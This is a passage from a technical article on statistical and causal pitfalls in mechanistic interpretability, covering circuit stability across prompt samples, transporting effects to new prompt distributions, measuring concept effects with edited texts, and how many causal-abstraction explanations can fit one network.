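With the Hoeffding sequence, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 tests for 90 percent and didn't reach 95 percent within the budget of 2,000. The 3-head circuit scored slightly higher than the 7-head one, but the difference is about as large as each score's margin of error, so it isn't good evidence that the smaller circuit is better. Researchers can compare two circuits more precisely by testing both on the same prompts with the same interventions and averaging the differences, because some of the variation between prompts then cancels.

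### Searching for failures and scanning many components

After a few failures, a researcher may want to test more cases like them. This makes the sample unrepresentative, so the plain average no longer estimates θ. Asiaee corrects for this by drawing each intervention from a mixture of the target distribution Π and a distribution q̃ that favors suspected failures:

q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃

The researcher then multiplies each score by Π/q, so that interventions drawn too often count for less. Suppose 10 percent of the interventions in Π always fail and the rest always succeed, so that θ is 0.9. If q̃ contains only the failing kind and α is 0.3, then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 37 percent of the tests fail, and the unweighted average is 0.63. Each success has a weight of 0.9/0.63, or about 1.43, which brings the average back to 0.9. The weights cannot exceed 1/(1 − α), which limits how much any single test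 can affect the result.

The correction works, but targeting failures didn't reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's comparison. Ordinary random sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that a poor reduced network agreed with the original less than 70 percent of the time, while sampling that adapted to past failures took 118. To show that a better network agreed at least 90 percent of the time, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and adaptive sampling took 3,800. There were only five trials of each, so the gap in the first comparison may be due to chance. Targeted sampling may still help someone who wants examples of failures as well as an estimate of how common they are.

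A more common problem arises when researchers test many components and report the best. If each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small has a 95 percent interval that misses the true value exactly 5 percent of the time, about seven intervals will miss. The highest score will also tend to be too high, because chance error probably helped that head rank first. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of comparisons. With δ = 0.05/144, getting within 0.05 for every head takes 1,732 tests per head instead of 738. Researchers can run fewer tests by dropping clearly weak heads early or by accepting a small proportion of false discoveries. They can also pick the best head on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

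### Circuits that change with the sample

Sampling error affects a circuit more than it affects a single average, because researchers have to decide which connections to include. Suppose they keep every connection with an average score above 0.10. If two connections have true averages of 0.101 and 0.099, a slightly different sample could easily reverse the decision on both.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. They call a component's effect a "volatile random variable". The randomness comes from drawing the prompts, since the effect on any given pair of prompts is fixed.

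Most methods for finding circuits don't calculate exact effects, since that would require separate runs for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to very small changes in that activation. These estimates only approximate the counterfactual. The standard deviation across prompts often exceeded the mean.

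Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on new samples, using three language models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| How the prompts changed | Average overlap between circuits |
|---|---|
| Random resamples of the original prompts (bootstrap) | 0.561 |
| New prompts from the same kind of generator | 0.790 |
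| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. One possible reason is that a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 percent of the originals. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because one of the tasks had no paraphrases.

In some cases, the choice of method mattered even more. In a one-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits had almost no connections in common after changes to how the method combined scores across prompts and what it replaced activations with. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating each search on at least 100 resamples and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, includes this kind of stability among its standard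 measures.

Better approximations can remove some of the instability, but none can remove the real differences in effect from prompt to prompt. Wu and colleagues modified an improved version of EAP, which adds up gradients between the corrupted and clean inputs, to give more weight to the steps where the activation changes most. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

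### Averages that hide opposite effects

In the XOR network, h1 has an average effect of zero even though changing it changes the output on every input. A less extreme version of this occurs when researchers steer a language model by adding a fixed vector to its activations to encourage some behavior. Steering often works on average, but Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that it has almost no effect on some prompts and is counterproductive on others. In tests of Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, steering was more reliable for a behavior when the differences between the paired examples used to build the vector pointed in similar directions.

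Wu and colleagues give a similar example with circuits. They found a circuit on one prompt and patched it to make the model favor plural verbs. When they patched the same circuit on another prompt, the model favored singular verbs instead.

An average can also make two mechanisms look like one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for circuits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. Their faithfulness score is 1 if a circuit reproduces the model's behavior and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

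| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The third circuit scores well on both tasks, but almost all of its connections come from at least one of the other two. Someone who saw only its score might conclude that the model uses a single mechanism for everything in the dataset.

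Researchers who patch a network have each prompt's outcome with and without the patch, so they can report how many outcomes rose, how many fell, and how widely the effects varied without any extra runs.

### The same network on different prompts

Even an exact average over one set of prompts may be wrong for another. In the AND network, the output is 1 if h1 and h3 are both 1, and h3 copies the input bit b. The output therefore equals b when h1 is set to 1 and is always 0 when h1 is set to 0. The average effect of h1 is P(b = 1), which depends on the set of prompts.

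| | Test prompts | Users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share with b = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Effect of h1 when b = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of h1 when b = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average effect of h1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Nothing in the network has changed. More test prompts would narrow the interval around 0.9 without bringing it any closer to 0.1.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this the problem of transportability: when can investigators use an experiment in one population to work out an effect in another? In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can reweight the results by age:

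P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here z is age, and the asterisk marks New York. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) explains that such a formula specifies which information must come from the experiment and which from observing the new population. In AND, z is b, and the average effect on users' prompts is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The researcher only needs to observe how often b is 1 in those prompts.

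Reweighting by the wrong variable can give a wrong answer. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the trial recorded language skills instead of age. Skills are correlated with age but don't affect how people respond. If New Yorkers simply acquire the same skills earlier and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without reweighting, and reweighting by skill would make it wrong.

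The same thing can happen with prompts. Suppose half the test prompts for AND have formal wording, and b is 1 in 80 percent of the formal prompts and 20 percent of the informal ones. The average effect of h1 is then 0.8 for formal prompts and 0.2 for informal ones. If half the users' prompts are also formal, reweighting by formality predicts an average effect of 0.5. But if b is 1 in only 20 percent of the users' prompts, both formal and informal, the true average is 0.2. Formality predicted the effect in the test prompts only because it was correlated with b.

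Pearl and Bareinboim represent differences between populations with selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams with an extra node S pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ. An effect is transportable if it can be rewritten using the do-calculus so that no term contains both S and a do-operator. The terms with a do-operator can then be estimated from the original experiment, and the terms with S from observations of the new population.

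### When the functions are known but the inputs are not

In medicine, leaving out an arrow from S to the outcome is a serious assumption about biology. In a network with unchanged weights, S can point only to the inputs, because every function inside the network is the same for every user. (If the company updates the model, S must also point to the parts that changed.) Taking z to be the whole input therefore always gives a correct formula:

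θ* = Σₓ P*(x) Y(x)

Y(x) is the exact score for input x, and P*(x) is how often users send x. If researchers have a sample of users' prompts, they can repeat the patching experiment on those prompts, so they don't need to transport a result from other prompts.

Transport theory is more useful when researchers don't have the prompts they want to generalize to. A company might keep its users' conversations private but publish the share of prompts in each language. Researchers could measure the average effect on test prompts in each language and reweight by those shares. This works if the average effect within each language is the same for test prompts and users' prompts. Knowing the network's weights doesn't guarantee that, because users' French prompts may differ from the French test prompts in other ways. Reweighting also can't help with a language the researchers never tested. They could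 still patch the model on new prompts in that language, but they would have to decide which prompts to use.

Suppose a fraction 1 − ε of users' prompts has the same distribution as the test prompts and nothing is known about the rest. Because the score is between 0 and 1, the average over users' prompts differs from the test average by at most ε. If ε is 0.05 and the test average is 0.97, the users' average is at least 0.92, before allowing for sampling error. If ε is unknown, any guarantee has to come from the worst case over all inputs.

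### Do circuits hold up on new prompts?

For language models, the wording of a prompt seems to be one of the variables that matter. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that required GPT-2 Small to match a verb to its subject. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

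That seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. But they compared circuits based on whole datasets, and averaging could hide differences between individual prompts. The two studies also used different paraphrases, and some wording changes may matter much more than others. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that the important differences also depend on the model. On the Mary and John task, GPT-2's circuits depended mainly on the order of the names, while those of Pythia-160M, another small model, were more sensitive to small changes in wording.

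To test whether circuits transfer, Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and found a circuit for each version. They then tested each circuit on another version of the same task and counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than that version's own circuit by more than the sampling noise.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
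|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Most pairs transferred in only one direction. This could mean that one circuit contains the other's mechanism plus something extra, so it doesn't prove that there are two separate mechanisms. But the losses could be large. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

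A circuit can also transfer to other prompts simply because its components matter for almost any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for individual prompts across six tasks and five models. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs, a median of 88.6 percent of the components in a prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. But removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, so many of the shared components were probably important for almost any task. Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but a median of only 3.9 percent of their components were shared in this way.

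### Do edits hold up on new prompts?

Researchers also use findings about circuits to edit facts in a model's weights, so they need to know which prompts an edit will affect. MEMIT, a widely used method, changes how certain middle layers respond to the subject of a fact. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on three models in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. When asked about a different fact concerning the same subject, the models favored the inserted answer over the correct one in 70 to 75 percent of cases. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might favor "Rome" over the correct name when asked who the tower's architect was. When asked the original question about a different subject, the models favored the inserted answer in 18 to 21 percent of cases.

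The usual tests of an edit can miss such problems because they often use the same prompt to make the edit and to check it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that success rates fell sharply for every method when the test was ordinary question answering, even for facts from the original benchmarks.

Edits can also work better in use than in tests. Benchmarks often check whether a model can immediately complete a sentence that depends on both an edited fact and another fact, and edited models usually do badly. Ye and colleagues edited recent chat models with standard methods and asked them similar questions, and a high proportion of their answers used the new fact correctly. They attribute this to the models' ability to recall the edited fact and combine it with others as they reason.

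## Do confounding and identification return when the cause is a concept?

The order of the names, which shapes GPT-2's circuits on the Mary and John task, is a human concept, as are the sentiment of a review and the honesty of an answer. Nobody knows of a single activation in a language model that is any one of these concepts. The network's functions are still fully known, but they take tokens and activations as inputs rather than concepts. To measure a concept's effect, a researcher therefore has to decide what counts as changing it, either in the input text or in the activations.

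### Concepts in the text

Suppose a model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and a researcher wants to know how much its predictions depend on what a review says about the food. Comparing its predictions for reviews that praise the food with those for reviews that criticize it would be confounded, because restaurants with good food tend to have good service too.

Let a be 1 if a review praises the food and b be 1 if it praises the service. The small network IGNORE always outputs b, so praise for the food has no effect on its output. Suppose each bit is 1 half the time and the two agree in 90 percent of reviews. The output is then 1 for 90 percent of the reviews that praise the food and 10 percent of the others, which misleadingly suggests that praise for the food affects the output. Adjusting for b removes this false effect, because some reviews praise one and not the other. If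 the two bits always agreed, positivity would fail, and no comparison of existing reviews could separate their effects.

Researchers can get around this by writing new reviews. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them, which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Each rewrite had to change what the review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leave everything else alone. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the rating falls from 4 stars to 2. For a model f, the effect of the concept on one review is then

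effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

The table shows the average change in stars when one aspect goes from negative to positive, both in ratings by people and in the predictions of a BERT model trained on the task.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT responded to food and noise about as much as people did, but more strongly to service and ambiance. The size of an effect also depends on what replaces the original value. Deleting a complaint about the food raised people's ratings by 1.37 stars, while turning it into praise raised them by 1.84.

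Abraham and colleagues used the edited pairs to test six methods that estimate concept effects without seeing the edits. None beat a simple baseline, and only two equaled it on any measure. For each review, the baseline finds another that already has the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's predictions for the two. Epidemiologists do much the same when they match each treated patient with a similar untreated one.

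The model's response to each text is known exactly, so the remaining question is whether the texts in each pair differ only in the concept. In 99 percent of the edits, most labelers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. But the edits were often extensive, with scores clustered around 0.28 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (completely different). Rewriting that much of a review could easily change its length or tone as well. The labels show whether the other three aspects stayed the same, but not whether unlabeled properties did.

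Language models can do the rewriting more cheaply, but with the same risk. *RATE* (2024) uses them to study reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, and warns that a request to reverse the sentiment may also alter the grammar or tone. A second rewrite that restores the original sentiment can reveal such changes. Suppose a positive text scores 0.8, its negative version scores 0.3, and the version rewritten back to positive scores 0.6. The first and last texts have the same sentiment, so the 0.2 difference must come from something else that the rewriting changed. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and is fairer because a language model wrote both.

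Models may also react to almost any change in a prompt, so *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends measuring the effect of harmless edits too, much as a drug trial includes a placebo. Suppose swapping a patient's gender changes 12 percent of a model's answers to medical questions, and replacing a few words with synonyms changes 11 percent. Most of the 12 percent may then have nothing to do with gender. But if the gender swap nearly always moves answers toward the same diagnosis and the synonyms don't, gender probably has an effect despite the similar totals.

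The effect of a concept can also vary between questions. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests whether models' explanations of their answers are faithful, allows for this with a Bayesian statistical model. It reports each effect as an average with a 90 percent credible interval.

### Texts from a known causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid editing by generating texts from a causal model they wrote. This model computes each concept from random noise and the concepts that influence it. A language model then turns the concepts into a text, using a template and an invented author as further exogenous variables. To produce a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it, and have the language model generate a new text. They keep all the exogenous values the same and turn off random sampling, so Pearl's three steps give an exact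 answer.

They built three datasets this way, about diagnosing diseases, screening job applicants and predicting workplace violence, and used them to test explanation methods on five models. Some methods give importance scores without a fixed scale, so Toker and colleagues also checked whether each method ranked the effects correctly. If one change moves a prediction by 0.3 and another by 0.1, scores of 20 and 5 pass this check. The best methods overall again used matching. They found similar texts using the internal representations of a model trained on the same dataset, but still made substantial errors. GPT-4o's predictions hardly changed with demographic concepts such as race, possibly because of its safety training.

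These answers are exact for the generated texts, but real résumés come from a process that nobody has written down. The causal model also determines what an effect includes. Suppose gender affects years of experience in this model, because of parental leave. Changing an applicant's gender then also changes the experience on the résumé, and the measured effect combines the response to both changes. Someone testing for discrimination might want only the direct effect of gender, with experience held fixed.

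A method that learns concepts from pairs of texts can't separate concepts that always change together. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the differences between paired texts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic change together in every pair, it won't learn a concept that corresponds to either one alone.

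### One concept value, many activation states

Changing activations directly avoids the need to rewrite text, but raises the same problem as changing total cholesterol. Total cholesterol includes LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind increases. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding variables together like this can also create confounding where there was none.

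Two neurons are enough to see how. Let n1 copy the input bit a and n2 copy b, where a and b are independent fair bits, and let the output be

y = 3n1 + n2

Suppose a researcher decides that the sum S = n1 + n2 represents sentiment. On the input (0,0), both S and the output y are 0. To find what y would have been if S had been 1, the researcher could set the neurons to (1,0), which gives y = 3, or to (0,1), which gives y = 1. Both are exact counterfactuals for the neurons, but the question about S has no answer until someone chooses between them.

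Averaging over inputs doesn't remove the ambiguity. The table shows the average output for each value of S, first in recordings and then under three ways of setting S.

| How S gets its value | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings, no intervention | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Draw both neurons from natural states with that sum | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Leave n1 alone and adjust n2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Leave n2 alone and adjust n1 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

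Raising S by 1 raises the output by 2, 1 or 3, depending on the method. Someone who compared the recordings with the third row would conclude that S and y are confounded. The reason becomes clear if we rewrite the output as

y = S + 2n1

S has an effect of only 1 when n1 stays fixed. But in the recordings, inputs with a high S usually also have n1 = 1, which adds to the output separately. The detail that S leaves out acts like an unrecorded common cause, even though neither neuron's relationship with the output is confounded.

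Zhu and colleagues illustrate the same situation with two shops that sell two products at different prices. Both owners want to know how total sales affect revenue. The first lets the mix of products vary as usual, while the second uses advertising to adjust sales of only one product. They reach different conclusions, and only the first owner's conclusion agrees with past sales records.

Zhu and colleagues prove that drawing from natural states always reproduces the recorded relationship, as long as the underlying variables aren't confounded. In the two-neuron network, this means patching both neurons from randomly chosen inputs that have the required S. But the result depends on how the inputs are distributed. If a were 1 on 80 percent of inputs and b on 20 percent, most states with S = 1 would be (1,0), and the average output for S = 1 would be about 2.9 instead of 2. Zhu and colleagues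 also show that if the underlying variables are confounded, some ways of setting the totals remove the confounding.

Epidemiologists and economists often study totals without being able to observe their parts. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, examine how this affects instrumental variable estimates. One study used restaurant prices as an instrument to estimate how calories affect body weight. If calories from restaurant meals and home cooking have different effects, and prices change only how much people eat in restaurants, the estimate measures the effect of restaurant calories. It could be wrong for a policy that changes what people cook. Tsao and colleagues argue that every causal claim about a total assumes some way of dividing the change among its parts, even if the assumption is unstated.

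Network researchers can check whether the division matters, because they can set every part. The LessWrong post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* summarizes a standard from earlier theoretical work, that a good high-level variable has the same effect however one implements it at the lower level. S fails this test when y = 3n1 + n2 but would pass if y = 2n1 + 2n2, since the output would then be 2S in every state. Similarly, two researchers might make a language model "more honest", one by adding a steering vector and the other by patching in activations from an honest answer. They may get different results because they put the model in different states, even if both have made it more honest by their own measure.

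### Matching a network to a high-level model

The theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues extended to neural networks, turns this standard into a definition. A high-level model is a small causal model in human terms, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". An alignment specifies which parts of the network hold each of the model's variables and how to translate the activations of those parts into values. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model.

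Researchers usually test this by swapping activations between inputs, as in the adding network that should output 14 after a swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction.

But two quite different high-level models can both reach an IIA of 1. In XOR, h1 holds a, h3 holds b, and the output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Consider two descriptions of the hidden layer:

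- **Separate bits:** the layer stores a and b, and the next step compares them.
- **Comparison:** the layer already stores D, which is 1 if a and b differ, and the next step copies D to the output.

The second description also passes the test, although the first seems obviously right. Patching D leaves h1 alone and sets h3 so that the two neurons differ exactly when a and b differ in the source input. For example, patching from (1,0) into (0,0) keeps h1 at 0 and sets h3 to 1. The output becomes 1, as the comparison model predicts, and the predictions are correct for all 16 pairs of inputs. No single neuron holds D. The alignment calculates it from h1 and h3, a step that the network performs only later.

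### How many explanations fit one small network?

To see how common such ambiguity is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search its possible circuits, and they found 85 that still gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed.

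They then asked which logic gate each neuron in a circuit could be computing. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total, not counting those that only swapped the labels 0 and 1. Conversely, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 places with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

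Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. When they trained networks on logic gates and increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places in the network where an algorithm could be located rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one such place, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

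Méloux and colleagues couldn't search a realistic network in full. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they examined only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who thinks this problem disappears in larger networks should explain why, though their result doesn't prove that language models have it.

Some of these explanations pass only because the test for circuits is lenient. It compares a circuit's outputs with those of the full network, without checking how the full network responds to patching. In OR, for example, h1 and h2 each pass alone. The 159 places passed the more demanding test of swapping activations. But the search for interpretations assigned each gate to a single neuron, so it missed any that spread a gate across several neurons.

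### Can any algorithm fit any network?

The comparison model of XOR works because h1 and h3 together preserve the whole input. Anything that depends on the input can therefore be calculated from them, whether or not the network has calculated it yet. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this. If the alignment can recode a layer's activations in any reversible way, then every algorithm for a task has a perfect alignment with every network that meets five conditions:

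- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no information is lost.
- In every layer, some activation state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to carry out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on the task.

The theorem covers swapping in values from actual inputs, which is how researchers normally test alignments. Sutter and colleagues consider its conditions realistic for most networks, though some may fail. So the existence of a perfect alignment is no evidence of how a network works unless what the alignment can compute is limited.

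The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such an alignment, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the Mary and John task. Their algorithm checks whether the person who gives something away is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task. Even so, non-linear alignments reached an IIA of 1 on models of every size when the models' weights were still random.

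A network with random weights can't do the task, so the alignment must have learned to do it. With the largest model, the most powerful alignments were nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

A smaller experiment shows how this affects claims about where a network stores information. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to check whether two pairs of inputs were either both equal or both unequal. With linear alignments, which use only weighted sums of activations, the result of each comparison was easy to find in the first two layers and harder to find in the third. With non-linear alignments, the difference between layers disappeared. These alignments also reached an IIA of over 80 percent in networks with random weights. One algorithm, which stored the first input, stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of alignment. Sutter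 and colleagues suspect that their alignments weren't powerful enough to extract that input.

### More data or a better question?

The separate-bits model and the comparison model of XOR predict the same result for every experiment. Whatever values a researcher gives h1 and h3, the output is 1 exactly when they differ, which is also the definition of D = 1. Even unlimited patching would not favor either model, because the functions are already known and the models differ only in how they describe them. This ambiguity differs from the identification problem in epidemiology, where a trial could settle a disagreement between two causal models that fit the same records.

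Patching can distinguish other competing explanations. For example, a single patch was enough to tell "h1 or h2" from "h1 and h2". Researchers with several explanations should therefore check whether any patch would give different results under them, and run it if so. If no such patch exists, they need another reason to prefer one explanation, such as simplicity.

Estimating the effect of a concept in text is closer to the epidemiologist's problem. A researcher knows the model's response to any two texts but may not know what else changed along with the concept. Better edits or more careful comparisons can help. For a sum such as S, the researcher has all the necessary data and only has to specify which activation states the question is about.

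### Limiting the alignment

The simplest response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear alignments. If each high-level variable has to be a weighted sum of activations, the comparison model of XOR fails, because no weighted sum of h1 and h3 is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. In the experiment with the largest Pythia model, linear alignments improved roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope. But the alignments sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear alignments in this case but say they can't formally justify the preference.

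Networks may also store some concepts in non-linear ways, which a linear alignment could miss. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition that included locating high-level variables in language models. The only team that entered that part achieved significant gains with methods that included non-linear ones. A complete ban on non-linear alignments would therefore exclude methods that could help locate concepts.

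Another option is to test alignments on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general rule. The competition's private test set for the Mary and John task likewise contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Such tests are good at catching memorization, but they can't rule out every misleading alignment, because the comparison model of XOR uses a simple rule that works on every possible input.

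Researchers faced a similar choice with probes, since a powerful enough probe can also learn a task by itself. They tried limiting the probe's complexity, measuring how accuracy increased with complexity, and checking how well the probe could learn arbitrary labels, but none of these became the accepted solution. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always settle the choice either. Méloux and colleagues couldn't single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments, and they question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

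### Accepting more than one explanation

Perhaps a single explanation isn't necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a network might be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Wu and Geiger defended DAS partly on these grounds in their reply to Makelov.

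Joshi and colleagues describe this using an equivalence class, a set of explanations that researchers can't distinguish with the available experiments. Their analogy is two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetized. The filings belong to one class until someone tests them with a magnet. A researcher can make claims about what all the explanations in a class share, but not about details on which they differ. In XOR, for example, both models imply that the output changes whenever h3 flips, but they differ on whether the layer "stores" the comparison.

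Khanzadeh and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. They start with a list of candidate explanations that fit the observations, find an intervention for which some candidates give different predictions, carry it out and discard the candidates whose predictions were wrong. They stop when the remaining candidates give the same predictions for every permitted intervention within a chosen limit, such as a maximum number of edits to an image. More than one candidate may be left, but if the original list included the true explanation, all of them correctly predict the results of the permitted interventions that nobody has run.

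They applied this to the image classifiers trained on pictures in which ink hue correlated with digit size. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to. The procedure's guarantees held for every permitted intervention whenever the true explanation was on the list.

The guarantee can fail without warning if the list of candidates is incomplete. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested networks that bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. The procedure could still finish normally and issue a guarantee that was wrong for interventions on that unit. Twenty extra randomly chosen interventions exposed 69 percent of these false guarantees.
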